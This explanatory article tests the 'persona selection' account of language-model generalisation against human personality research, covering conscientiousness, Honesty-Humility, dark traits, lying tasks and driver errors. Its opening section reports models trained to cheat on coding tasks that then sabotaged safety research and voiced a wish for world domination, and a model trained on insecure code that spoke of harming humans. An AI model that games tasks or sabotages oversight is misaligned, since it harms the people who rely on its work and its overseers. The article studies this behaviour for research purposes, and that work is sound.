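# Which human trait correlations are real, and which do language models invent or amplify?

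## What does it mean to say that traits go together?

Personality traits are lasting differences in how people tend to act, think and feel. For more than a century, psychologists have measured which traits occur together in the same people. Their findings now also matter to the researchers who build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. These models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people are like. One way to explain a model's odd behavior is to ask what sort of character it has learned.

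Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has explained some odd training results in this way. When its researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* attributes this to the inference that someone who cheats on coding tasks is perhaps subversive or malicious, and that a malicious person would do the other things too. The full-length version, *The Persona Selection Model* by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives the general rule that two behaviours go together in a model because "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". The rule also covers a model that learned to write code with security holes and then spoke of harming humans, and one that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered as if it were the 19th century, saying that the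 United States had 38 states.

Read literally, this is a claim about people, and researchers can check it. The bird names need little checking, because most of the writers who used the old names lived when those names were current. For the code, researchers need to find out whether people who do sloppy or dishonest work are more likely to wish others harm, and if so, by how much. If the link is strong, a model that moves from bad code to malice has learned something true about people. Otherwise, the model got the link from somewhere else.

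### Reading a correlation

Psychologists measure how closely two traits rise and fall together across people with a correlation, written r, which ranges from -1 to 1. At 1, a person's score on one trait exactly predicts their score on the other, while at 0 it doesn't help predict the other score. A negative correlation means that people high on one trait tend to be low on the other.

By a convention that the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed in 1988, .10 counts as small, .30 as medium and .50 as large. Cohen relied mainly on impression for these labels, as Gignac and Szodorai observe in *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* (2016), and it is more informative to count heads. Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, sets out a conversion that Dunlap published in 1994. If both traits follow a bell curve, the chance that someone above average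 on one trait is also above average on the other is

0.5 + arcsin(r) / π.

Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) describe this quantity as the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who is higher on one trait is also higher on the other. Half of this chance is the share of the population that is above average on both traits. The table gives these figures, and its last column relies on the same bell-curve assumption.

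| r | Of people above average on one trait, share above average on the other | Of everyone, share above average on both | Of the top 5% on one trait, share in the top 5% on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| .1 | 53% | 27% | 7% |
| .3 | 60% | 30% | 14% |
| .5 | 67% | 33% | 24% |

These departures from chance are smaller than the word "correlated" tends to suggest. In Wuensch's example, the heights of fathers and sons correlated at .40 in data that Karl Pearson published in 1896. Height runs in families, but at a correlation of .40, the son of a taller-than-average man still has more than a one in three chance of being shorter than average.

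The last column matters most for claims about malice, because serious malice is rare. If carelessness and malice correlated at .3, about 14% of the most careless 5% of people would also be among the most malicious 5%. That is nearly three times the base rate, but the other 86% would not be in that group. The rule that people who do one thing are more likely to do another holds at both r = .1 and r = .5, so it doesn't determine how far a model should move.

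A correlation also doesn't show why two traits go together. Carelessness and hostility might go together because one causes the other, or because both decline with age.

### What measurement error takes away

Researchers rarely observe a trait directly. They add up the answers to a questionnaire, and some of the differences between people's totals come from misread items, passing moods and guesswork. Reliability is the share of the differences in scores that does not come from such error. Random error in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* gives the relation, which goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904. Rearranged, it reads:

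observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

*Personality and Well-Being Across and Within Relationship Status* reports reliabilities of .86 for conscientiousness (the tendency to be organised, diligent, careful and dutiful) and .79 for agreeableness (compassion, respect and trust) on a widely used questionnaire. The square root of their product is .82. If the two traits truly correlated at .40, the correlation observed with these scales would on average be .40 × .82 = .33, and even a perfect correlation would show up as only .82. Dividing an observed .33 by .82 gives an estimated true correlation of about .40. Shorter and rougher scales shrink correlations more. With two reliabilities of .66, a true .40 shrinks to .26.

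Comparisons between people and models have to allow for random error in the scores, which lowers correlations. A model may answer a long questionnaire more consistently than a bored volunteer does. Its scores would then contain less random error, and its correlations would be higher even if the underlying link were the same as in people. A correlation of .40 in a model's answers, compared with an observed .33 in people, therefore doesn't by itself show that the model exaggerates the link.

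The correction accounts only for random error, not for errors that push both scores in the same direction. One such error is the halo effect, in which a general good or bad impression of a person influences ratings of their separate traits.

### The trait systems

Most personality research uses the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, divide each trait into three narrower facets. Conscientiousness splits into organisation ("Keeps things neat and tidy"), productiveness ("Is efficient, gets things done") and responsibility ("Is dependable, steady"). The five traits are distinct but somewhat correlated. *Effect of MDMA-assisted therapy on mood and anxiety symptoms in advanced-stage cancer*, the protocol of a trial that uses this inventory, cites average correlations of .54 to .55 between facets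 of the same trait. The average between different traits is .20 to .24, ignoring the sign. A correlation of .2 between two of the Big Five is therefore ordinary, while a correlation of .6 would suggest that the two scales measure much the same thing.

The HEXACO model dates from the early 2000s. *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100* (Lee and Ashton, 2016) lists its six dimensions as Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience. According to Lee and Ashton's scale descriptions in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, people who score very high on Honesty-Humility, the dimension that matters here, avoid manipulating others, feel little temptation to break rules, and care little for luxury or status, while very low scorers flatter others to get what they want and will break rules for personal profit.

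The Dark Triad consists of narcissism (grandiosity and a sense of entitlement), Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness, usually together with impulsiveness). Researchers measure all three on a continuum in the general population, so a high score is not a diagnosis. Some researchers add everyday sadism and call the four traits the Dark Tetrad.

Traits can correlate partly because their definitions overlap. Honesty-Humility includes a reluctance to break rules, so the finding that low scorers break more rules partly restates the questionnaire. Psychopathy scales often include impulsiveness, which overlaps with carelessness. But the sample items for conscientiousness concern tidiness, efficiency and dependability. If people who score low on those items also wished others harm, the wording alone could not explain the correlation.

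### Personas and the Assistant

A language model acquires its version of these traits in two broad phases. During pre-training, it learns to predict how text continues in a large collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Predicting well requires some representation of the people in the text. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which David writes a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the job himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what David wants and what he is prepared to do. A persona is a character that a model can simulate in this way, understood as a bundle of traits.

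Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, often alongside training by reward, in the post-training phase that turns a pre-trained model into a chatbot. The Assistant is the persona that the chatbot is meant to present to users. Marks and colleagues distinguish this persona from the system that produces its words, as one would distinguish a character in a novel from the novelist. They hold that post-training mostly selects and refines a persona that pre-training had already made available.

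This way of thinking assumes that traits correlate. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines latent personas as "collections of correlated propensities", and adds that the traits in each bundle correlate in the pre-training data. Traits that appear together in those texts may not occur together in people, and the two claims are easy to confuse. In the comments under the forum copy of *The persona selection model*, a critic objected that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning and merely untrained. The reply defended the link "as an empirical fact about the pre-training distribution", which is a claim about text.

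### Four meanings of "careless people are malicious"

Carelessness and malice can go together in four senses, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

In the ordinary sense, two traits go together when they are correlated across people. Researchers measure both traits in, say, a thousand people, by questionnaire or by counting behaviors, and calculate the correlation coefficient, r.

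People also have beliefs about which traits go together, which psychologists call an implicit personality theory. Researchers measure these beliefs by asking people how likely a careless person is to be cruel, for example, or by having them rate strangers on both traits. The link people believe in may not match the one found by measuring the traits themselves. These beliefs shape novels, gossip, reference letters and news reports. Writers also select their material, and they seldom write about a careless clerk who harms nobody. A model could therefore learn the trait links in its training text perfectly and still be wrong about people.

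Researchers also collect answers from models, and they do this in several ways. They can ask a model to estimate how strongly two traits correlate in people, which is close to asking for its implicit personality theory. They can have it play several hundred different people and correlate the resulting scores. Or they can give it a questionnaire about itself, but then they need many models, or many versions of one model, to compute a correlation. A model could do well on the first task and badly on the second. For example, it could correctly estimate that two traits correlate at .2 but play a set of characters in which the correlation is different.

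In the last case, training, a researcher pushes one trait up and watches whether another moves, an effect called spillover. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, a list of proposed projects from early 2026, posed as an open question which traits "naturally correlate under fine tuning". Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) took up that question with 24 traits and three models in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They also tested whether correlations between traits in humans predict spillover. The human-based forecast ranked the trait pairs in only roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of .32 with the spillover from fine-tuning. This figure also mixes two of the four senses, because the researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, supply the human correlations.

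Spillover also differs from correlation because it can depend on which trait is trained. Carelessness and malice have a single correlation, but training a model to be careless can change its malice by a different amount than training it to be malicious changes its carelessness. Hunter and colleagues used the effect of training trait B on trait A to predict the effect of training A on B. Their predictions correlated at just .18 with the actual effects when they used fine-tuning, and at .56 when they trained by reward. So there may be no single number for how strongly two traits are linked in a model, even where there is one for people.

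### Amplified and invented links

An amplified link has the same sign in models and in people, but is stronger in models than measurement error in the human data can explain. Identifying one requires the human correlation, the reliabilities of the two human measures, and a model correlation clearly above the human correlation after it is corrected for measurement error. In the worked example, the corrected human correlation is .40, so a model correlation of .42 would count as reproducing the human link, and one of .80 as amplifying it.

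The model's characters must also vary about as much as real people do. If a researcher prompts only for very good and very bad characters, the correlations will be high whatever the model has learned, because leaving out the middle of a population inflates r.

An invented link appears in models but is near zero or reversed in people. This verdict needs more evidence than the first because it requires showing that something is absent. A study of 100 people that finds r = .03 has a margin of error of about .20, so it cannot rule out a modest link. With 1,000 people, the margin shrinks to about .06, and "near zero" becomes a fair description. The human measures must also be reliable enough to detect a link if one exists. If nobody has measured the two traits together in people, the right verdict is "unknown", however strange the link looks.

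These definitions are harder to apply to spillover, because a shift in a model's scores after training is not on the same scale as r. The direction can still be compared. If training a model on one trait also raises another that is unrelated to it or negatively correlated with it in people, the link counts as invented. Calling a spillover amplified requires first working out how large a shift the human correlation would predict.

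## Are conscientious people less antisocial?

Conscientious people are modestly less antisocial, and how much less depends on the conduct. Among the Big Five, low conscientiousness is the best predictor of skipping classes, cheating in exams and deliberately working slowly. It predicts aggression much less well, and it barely predicts lying for money when nobody can check. Low agreeableness and low Honesty-Humility are better predictors of harming or exploiting other people.

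### Misconduct and aggression

Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies and give the larger ones more weight. *Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026), by Wilmot, Ones and Wiernik, combines 46 meta-analyses covering more than 850,000 people. Its outcomes include workplace misconduct, gambling and reckless driving. The table lists those closest to dishonesty and malice. The two middle columns give the observed correlation, followed in brackets by the correlation corrected for measurement error.

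| Outcome | People | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness, with agreeableness held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace deviance, all kinds | 15,161 | −.29 (−.37) | −.28 (−.36) | −.28 |
| Deviance against the employer | 11,830 | −.33 (−.41) | −.25 (−.32) | −.34 |
| Deviance against coworkers | 10,426 | −.19 (−.23) | −.31 (−.39) | −.11 |
| Workplace deviance, rated by others | 3,332 | −.15 (−.22) | −.18 (−.26) | −.15 |
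| Cheating in tests and coursework | 3,448 | −.23 (−.29) | −.17 (−.22) | −.24 |
| Antisocial behavior | 14,892 | −.24 (−.30) | −.37 (−.46) | −.16 |
| Aggression | 11,149 | −.16 (−.19) | −.32 (−.40) | −.06 |
| Aggression in the laboratory | 935 | −.04 (−.05) | −.20 (−.25) | +.04 |

The last column is a calculation from the other figures. Conscientious people also tend to be agreeable: the two traits correlate at .27, or .35 after correction, in data on about a million people. So conscientious people might behave better partly because they are nicer. Regression separates the two with the formula

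weight of conscientiousness = (c − a × t) / (1 − t²),

where c and a are the outcome's correlations with conscientiousness and agreeableness, and t is the correlation between the traits. For antisocial behavior, which covers crime, bullying and delinquency, this gives (−.30 + .46 × .35) / (1 − .35²), or −.16. About half of the original link is left. The results are rough, because the three correlations come from different samples.

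Workplace deviance means voluntary behavior that breaks an organisation's important norms and harms the organisation or its members. Researchers divide it into acts against the employer, such as theft or slow work, and acts against coworkers, such as insults. People who do one often do the other (the two correlate at about .62). Conscientiousness predicts acts against the employer more strongly than agreeableness does, but agreeableness is the stronger predictor of acts against coworkers. When agreeableness is held constant, conscientiousness keeps most of its link with acts against the employer but loses about half of its link with acts against coworkers.

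These 2026 figures partly reuse earlier data. About nine-tenths of the people in the first row come from *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (Pletzer, Bentvelzen and colleagues, 2019). The ranking goes back at least to 2007, when *Interpersonal deviance, organizational deviance* (Berry, Ones and Sackett) found that agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability were the Big Five traits most strongly linked to both kinds of deviance.

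Results in *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues, 2026) fit the same division. The researchers asked roughly 700 American workers how often they did things like taking company property or shoving a colleague. Low scores on a scale aligned with conscientiousness best predicted poor work, absence and wasted time. Scales for attention-seeking, impulsive risk-taking and passive resistance best predicted overt misconduct and hostility to coworkers. Three of the four authors work for the company that makes the tests, and the workers reported their own behavior.

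Successive meta-analyses have found nearly the same correlation between conscientiousness and antisocial behavior outside work, such as crime and aggression. The corrected correlation was −.29 in a 2001 analysis and −.31 in *Personality, antisocial behavior, and aggression* (Jones, Miller and Lynam, 2011). For agreeableness, the correlations were −.39 and −.51. *FFM facets and their relations with different forms of antisocial behavior* (2018), which analyzed narrower traits, found the most consistent links for antagonism and disinhibition. Disinhibition overlaps with low conscientiousness.

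Publication bias probably doesn't explain the results. Wilmot and colleagues report that 26 of the 46 meta-analyses tested for it, and none of those found more than a negligible amount. A bigger problem is that in most of the studies, people rate both their own personality and their own misconduct, so a habit of giving flattering answers can affect both scores. When someone else rates the misconduct, the corrected correlation with conscientiousness falls from −.37 to −.22. Part of that drop may occur because coworkers and supervisors don't see all the misconduct.

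Laboratory measures of aggression avoid both problems. In a typical experiment, the participant can punish an opponent with an unpleasant noise, and the researcher records how loud and how long it is. *Laboratory Aggression and Personality Traits* gathered 54 such studies, nine of which measured conscientiousness. Across the 935 participants in those nine, conscientiousness correlated with aggression at −.04, with a margin of error of about .06. The correlation for agreeableness was still −.20. Laboratory tasks are brief and artificial, which should weaken every correlation, but that can't easily explain why only agreeableness kept a clear link to aggression.

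Conscientious people do tend to be more reliable, according to records and other people's ratings. Conscientiousness had a corrected correlation of −.37 with a mixture of poor attendance, disciplinary actions, substance use and failure to follow directions across 59,076 people. The correlation for agreeableness was only −.12.

### How many conscientious people are antisocial anyway?

The corrected correlation of −.30 between conscientiousness and antisocial behavior is a typical value. The next table applies it to 1,000 people, assuming both traits follow a bell curve. It sorts people into fifths by conscientiousness and shows how many in each fifth are among the 100 most antisocial.

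| Conscientiousness | Share above average in antisocial behavior | Share in the most antisocial tenth | Number among the 100 most antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 33% | 4% | 8 |
| Second highest | 43% | 7% | 13 |
| Middle | 50% | 9% | 18 |
| Second lowest | 57% | 12% | 24 |
| Lowest fifth | 67% | 19% | 37 |

The least conscientious fifth of people are almost five times as likely as the most conscientious to be in the most antisocial tenth, but four in five of them are not in it. Most people in that tenth come from outside the least conscientious fifth, and a third of the most conscientious people are more antisocial than average. A language model that had learned this link at its true strength would put about one in five of its least conscientious characters in the most antisocial tenth.

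Agreeableness is more strongly correlated with antisocial behavior than conscientiousness is. Its corrected correlation is −.46, which implies that about 24% of the least agreeable fifth of people are in the most antisocial tenth, compared with 2% of the most agreeable fifth.

The shares in the extreme groups are approximate because misconduct does not follow a bell curve. Most people report little or none, and a few report a lot. The skew was strong enough that Boudreaux and colleagues had to transform their scores before analysing them.

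### Which parts of conscientiousness carry the link?

The HEXACO questionnaire divides conscientiousness into prudence (thinking before acting), diligence (working hard), organisation (keeping order) and perfectionism (attending to detail and checking for mistakes). In *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model*, Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues (2020) pooled 29 studies to see how each part of conscientiousness and of the other five HEXACO traits relates to workplace deviance.

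| Trait or part of a trait | Observed r | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | −.35 | −.42 |
| – Fairness | −.42 | −.52 |
| – Sincerity | −.28 | −.36 |
| – Modesty | −.23 | −.30 |
| – Greed avoidance | −.21 | −.25 |
| Conscientiousness | −.33 | −.39 |
| – Prudence | −.29 | −.38 |
| – Diligence | −.28 | −.36 |
| – Organisation | −.25 | −.31 |
| – Perfectionism | −.16 | −.22 |
| Agreeableness | −.17 | −.21 |

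People who act on impulse or avoid effort break more rules at work. Perfectionism, the part of conscientiousness closest to careful work, has the weakest link to rule-breaking. In a combined analysis of 2,570 people that held the other parts constant, people who checked their work more carefully reported more deviance, though the effect was tiny and could easily come from overlap between the scales. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that inattention to detail by itself signals bad intent (see the next section).

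Diligence also has a stronger negative correlation with deviance against the employer (−.45, corrected) than with deviance against coworkers (−.29, corrected). Someone who dislikes effort has an obvious reason to arrive late or work slowly, but less reason to insult a coworker.

The figure for agreeableness is closer to zero than the −.36 in the first table, but the two questionnaires define the trait somewhat differently. HEXACO agreeableness consists of forgivingness, gentleness, flexibility and patience. Some of what Big Five agreeableness covers belongs to other HEXACO traits, and much of the tendency to exploit people falls under low Honesty-Humility.

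At work, then, Honesty-Humility and conscientiousness predict deviance almost equally well. Each also contributes separately, with weights of −.26 and −.27 when all six HEXACO traits are in one equation. In the 2019 meta-analysis, the six HEXACO traits together explained 32% of the variance in workplace deviance, compared with 19% for the Big Five.

Some of that advantage comes from the overlap in wording between Honesty-Humility and rule-breaking. The strongest predictor is fairness, which means avoiding fraud and corruption, and one of its items is about whether the person would steal a million dollars if certain of never being caught. To find out whether the trait predicts anything beyond this overlap, researchers need to watch people who have a chance to cheat.

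### Lying for money

In the coin-toss task, a participant tosses a coin in private and earns money only for reporting heads. The die-roll task works the same way, with a payment for reporting a specified number. The researcher never learns any one person's result, so nobody risks exposure. But the researcher knows how often an honest group would win, so any excess of reported wins must come from lying.

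Suppose that a share d of the participants would claim a win whatever they rolled, and the rest tell the truth. If the chance of a real win is p, the share of people who report a win is

P(win reported) = d + (1 − d) × p,

and so d = (P − p) / (1 − p). In one study with a one-in-four chance of winning, half of the participants claimed the prize. That makes d equal to (.50 − .25) / .75, or one third. In another with the same odds, 26.3% claimed it, which puts d below 2%.

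In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the raw data from 16 such studies, with 5,002 responses. The prize was usually five euros. They built the formula above into a regression so that chance would not weaken the measured links between lying and personality. They estimated that 26% of people were willing to lie, with a plausible range from 19% to 34%.

The next table shows how each trait changed the odds of lying. An odds ratio of .50 means the odds halve for each standard deviation higher a person scores on the trait, and 1 means no change. Each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' model.

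| Trait | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio alongside Honesty-Humility and the other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | .53 (.47–.60) | .53 (.46–.60) |
| Conscientiousness (HEXACO) | .86 (.77–.96) | .94 (.84–1.05) |
| Conscientiousness (Big Five) | .85 (.70–1.03) | .94 (.76–1.14) |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | .91 (.82–1.01) | 1.09 (.97–1.23) |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | .75 (.62–.89) | .97 (.78–1.21) |

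Among people one standard deviation below average on Honesty-Humility, 38% were willing to lie, compared with 15% of those one standard deviation above. The corresponding figures for conscientiousness are roughly 29% and 23%, and most of that difference disappears after controlling for Honesty-Humility. Taken alone, Big Five agreeableness predicts willingness to lie better than conscientiousness does, but it adds nothing beyond Honesty-Humility.

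We can compare these results with the earlier correlations by treating willingness to lie as a continuous tendency that sometimes crosses a threshold. The odds ratios then correspond to correlations of about −.33 for Honesty-Humility and −.08 for conscientiousness. Correcting for error in the conscientiousness questionnaire, which had a reliability of .75, strengthens the conscientiousness correlation only to about −.10, compared with a corrected correlation of −.39 between conscientiousness and workplace deviance.

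Heck and colleagues also checked whether Honesty-Humility predicts lying only because its questionnaire asks about dishonesty. Modesty and greed avoidance, which are not about fraud, had odds ratios of .64 and .67, close to the .63 for fairness. The link was also no weaker in studies with at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the task, so it is unlikely that participants were just keeping their answers consistent.

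They also tested a subtler role for conscientiousness. Lee and Ashton, who developed the HEXACO model, had suggested that people low in Honesty-Humility would be less inclined to break laws if they were also conscientious, because conscientious people like rules and order. The data were 14 times as likely if conscientiousness had no such effect as if it did.

A newer study found a similar result for self-control, which is closely related to conscientiousness. In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024) gave 1,916 people two chances to lie for money, about five weeks apart. Self-control was unrelated to lying, as were the "lie scales" that psychologists add to questionnaires to catch people who present themselves too favorably. Several versions of Big Five agreeableness did predict lying. Adding Honesty-Humility improved the predictions from every version, but none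 of them added to what Honesty-Humility already predicted.

Honesty-Humility predicts even a single lie for a few euros too closely for the lie to be a mere whim. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024) also found notable consistency in who lied when they measured lying three times in 1,916 people, up to three years apart.

The tasks leave out much of ordinary misconduct. The stakes are small, any loss falls on a research budget, and lying saves no effort. This last point may explain why conscientiousness predicts cheating in coursework but hardly predicts lying about a die roll. A student who has not studied has a reason to cheat that a diligent student lacks, but nobody can prepare for a die roll. If so, the link between low conscientiousness and dishonesty comes largely from situations where cheating saves work.

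### Do antisocial traits share a core?

The Dark Triad traits describe antisocial attitudes more directly than the Big Five do, and they also predict misconduct. Boudreaux and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis in which the three traits together explained about 28% of the variation in counterproductive behavior at work. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a meta-analysis which found that people with more psychopathic traits also do their assigned tasks less well.

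Researchers disagree about which of the three matters most. In the 2012 analysis, narcissism was the strongest predictor and psychopathy a weak one. *Portrait of a workplace deviant*, a later meta-analysis, ranked Machiavellianism and psychopathy among the strongest predictors of both kinds of deviance. Agreeableness was also among the strongest for acts against coworkers, and conscientiousness for acts against the employer. Such reversals are common when predictors overlap, because small differences between samples then determine which one appears strongest.

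People high on one dark trait tend to be high on the others. In 2018, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed that all the dark traits express a single disposition, the dark factor of personality, or D. D is a tendency to put one's own benefit above other people's, to accept or even enjoy the harm that results, and to hold beliefs that justify this. In their view, each dark trait is D plus something of its own, such as grandiosity in narcissism or impulsiveness in psychopathy.

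If the dark traits have only D in common, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their correlations with D. For example, two traits that each correlate at .7 with D should correlate at .49 with each other. And if D is what makes people behave badly, the traits should lose most of their predictive power once D is held constant.

Hilbig and colleagues tested the second prediction on their 1,916 participants. All the dark traits, including everyday sadism, correlated with lying for money, and what the traits share accounted for almost all of these correlations. This is better evidence for a core than overlap between questionnaires alone, because the study measured behavior rather than just more questionnaire answers.

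Overlap alone would be weak evidence of a single underlying disposition, because any set of positively correlated scales yields a common factor. The content of that factor also depends on which scales are included. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes* addresses this second problem by testing about 63,000 combinations of antisocial traits to see how many, and which, come close to capturing D. The answer matters for much of the older literature because, if three traits capture D incompletely, a study that controls for the other two may attribute to psychopathy an effect that belongs to D.

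Another objection is that D is an old trait under a new name. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* reports that some researchers argue low Honesty-Humility or low Big Five agreeableness explains the common core better. The cheating studies support Honesty-Humility over agreeableness, at least for lying. They are less useful for distinguishing low Honesty-Humility from D, since both describe people who are willing to exploit others for gain. Neither side thinks the common core is low conscientiousness.

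## Are careless people, rule-breakers and malicious people the same people?

They are mostly different people, though the groups overlap. Drivers who say they make many mistakes also say they break many rules, but that link disappears when a computer records their driving. Rule-breaking and hostility go together more reliably, at least in people who break rules in many settings. How rule-following relates to kindness depends largely on what the rules require.

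Carelessness and intent can produce the same outcome. A driver who runs a red light may have missed it or ignored it, and a security hole in a program may be accidental or deliberate. Researchers therefore have to measure carelessness and defiance separately to learn whether they occur in the same people.

### Errors and violations on the road

Psychologists have studied this most thoroughly in drivers. Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990), in *Errors and violations on the roads*, asked 520 drivers how often they did various things wrong while driving. The answers fell into three groups: deliberate violations, dangerous errors and fairly harmless lapses. *Impulsive and Self-Regulatory Processes in Risky Driving Among Young People*, which uses a later version of the same Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, gives typical items: ignoring the speed limit on a motorway is a violation, nearly hitting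 a cyclist while turning is an error, and leaving a roundabout by the wrong exit is a lapse.

Violations became rarer with age, but errors did not. Men of all ages reported more violations than women. Women reported more lapses, though Reason and colleagues allowed that women may simply have been more honest. The researchers concluded that violations come from motives and social pressures, and errors from the limits of attention and memory. Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995), in *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, found the same three groups of behaviour among more than 1,600 drivers.

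Drivers who score high on violations also tend to score high on errors. In *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, de Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015) reanalysed answers from 975 new drivers and found a correlation of .52 between the two scores. At that correlation, about two in three drivers who are above average on violations are also above average on errors. But the researchers could not tell whether the link was real or came from a habit of giving high answers to any question.

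Data from driving simulators point to the habit. *Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training* (De Winter, Wieringa and colleagues, 2007) studied 520 learners at Dutch driving schools, each of whom drove a simulator for nearly six hours. Software logged 52 kinds of failure, which fell into two groups: violations, such as speeding on the motorway or driving less than a second behind the next car, and errors, such as drifting from the middle of the lane. The two groups correlated at −.10, so learners who committed more violations made, if anything, slightly fewer errors.

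Skill may explain why the relationship is negative. Quicker learners committed more violations but fewer errors, and people who handle a car well can drive faster without making more errors. De Winter and colleagues cite one study in which drivers with better steering took bends faster, and another in which skid-control training led to more speeding.

The software could not detect intent, however, so the researchers inferred it from which failures occurred together. One of the best markers of the "violation" group was working the clutch too abruptly, which looks more like haste than defiance. The two groups accounted for only 12% of the variation in failures. The simulator data are good evidence against a correlation as high as .52, but they don't establish that the true figure is negative.

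Violations and errors also differ in what they predict. The table gives correlations from the 2015 review by de Winter, Dodou and Stanton.

| Compared with | Violations | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that drivers report | .13 | .09 |
| Accidents on record | .04 | −.03 |
| Measured speed | .24 | −.08 |
| Age, among 975 new drivers | −.32 | −.01 |
| Thrill-seeking, among 101 older drivers | .29 | −.07 |

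The accident figures are low partly because accidents are rare. Even a perfect measure of a driver's risk could not predict who happens to crash in a given period. If drivers have m accidents each on average, and their underlying risk follows an exponential distribution (many drivers at low risk and a few at high risk), the highest possible correlation is

r = √(m / (m + 1)).

When drivers average half an accident each, as is typical in a three-year survey, the highest possible correlation with accident counts is .58. The observed correlation of .13 for violations would then correspond to a correlation of about .22 with underlying risk.

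Critics think even .13 is too high. *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor* estimates that the true correlation between violations and accidents is below .07 and probably very close to zero. *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents* tested four samples and found that the questionnaire predicted self-reported accidents but not recorded crashes. The correlation with speed is safer evidence because it doesn't rely on drivers' memory or candour. It also supports the distinction between the two scales, because speed correlates with admitted violations but not with admitted errors.

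Offenders show the same contrast. In a study that de Winter and colleagues cite, 50 people with a recent history of driving under the influence reported more violations than 106 other drivers, but the two groups did not differ significantly in errors.

### Everyday lapses

Everyday carelessness usually consists of what psychologists call cognitive failures, slips in tasks a person can normally manage. *The Relationship between Negative Affect and Reported Cognitive Failures* lists examples such as forgetting appointments, leaving mail unanswered and missing street signs. According to *Measuring Failures Proneness*, a person's tendency to make such slips is largely stable and predicts accidents and unsafe behavior at work.

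In *Association of Personality with Cognitive Failure among Japanese Middle-Aged and Older Adults*, Iwasa, Yoshida and colleagues (2022) surveyed 373 people in Tokyo aged 40 to 84 and put the Big Five into one equation with age, health, sleep and other circumstances. People reported more minor lapses if they were less conscientious (a weight of −.30 for conscientiousness), slept badly (−.23 for sleep quality) or were more neurotic (.16). Agreeableness did not significantly predict minor lapses or either kind of memory failure in the study, so forgetful people in this sample were not noticeably unkind. The study could have missed a weak link, because its questionnaire had only two items for each trait and a sample of that size leaves a margin of error of about .10.

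Low conscientiousness goes with both lapses and antisocial behavior, so the two should be somewhat correlated. If conscientiousness is their only connection, the expected correlation is roughly .09, the product of conscientiousness's correlations with lapses (about −.30) and with antisocial behavior (−.30, the corrected value from the previous section). Of people who are more absent-minded than average, about 53% would then be more antisocial than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Other shared causes could raise or lower this figure, but only a strong one would make absent-mindedness a useful sign of malice.

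All these results are in some doubt because people often don't notice their own mistakes, which makes self-reports a poor measure of carelessness. *A Nomothetic Span Approach to the Construct Validation of Sustained Attention Consistency* reports a typical correlation of only about .15 between self-reported cognitive failures and objective measures of steady attention. A link between real carelessness and real misconduct could therefore be stronger than it appears in questionnaires. The simulator study is valuable because it counted mistakes directly, and it still found no positive link with violations.

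### Do people who break one rule break others?

Deliberate rule-breaking is a better sign of other problems. In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), the criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi attributed it to low self-control. They argued that most crimes offer quick, easy rewards and take little planning, so they appeal to people who give little weight to later consequences. The theory therefore predicts that carelessness and crime go together, and that the same people also drink more, skip more classes and have more accidents.

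Malice has only a small part in this account. A thief with little self-control wants the money and gives no thought to the owner. Gottfredson and Hirschi counted insensitivity to other people as one element of low self-control, but being indifferent to harm is different from wanting it.

Critics called the theory circular. If researchers infer low self-control from drinking and speeding, its correlation with crime shows only that drinking, speeding and crime go together. The criminologists Travis Pratt and Francis Cullen answered part of this objection in a 2000 meta-analysis. Low self-control correlated with crime at more than .20 whether studies measured it through attitudes or behavior.

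The theory is harder to reconcile with the finding that self-control did not predict who lied for money, because such a quick, easy gain should tempt people with little self-control.

*The Generality of Deviance in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Osgood and colleagues, 1988) tested whether different kinds of misbehavior share a cause. The researchers followed young Americans from age 18 to 23 and asked them about crime, heavy drinking, marijuana, other illegal drugs and dangerous driving. A single general tendency could explain nearly all the correlations among these behaviors. But it didn't explain much of the variation in each one, and some of that unexplained variation was stable from year to year. A heavy drinker was more likely than average to commit crimes, but the drinking also had lasting causes unrelated to crime.

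De Winter and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which criminal behavior correlated with driving citations at .39. At that correlation, about 63% of people above average on one would be above average on the other.

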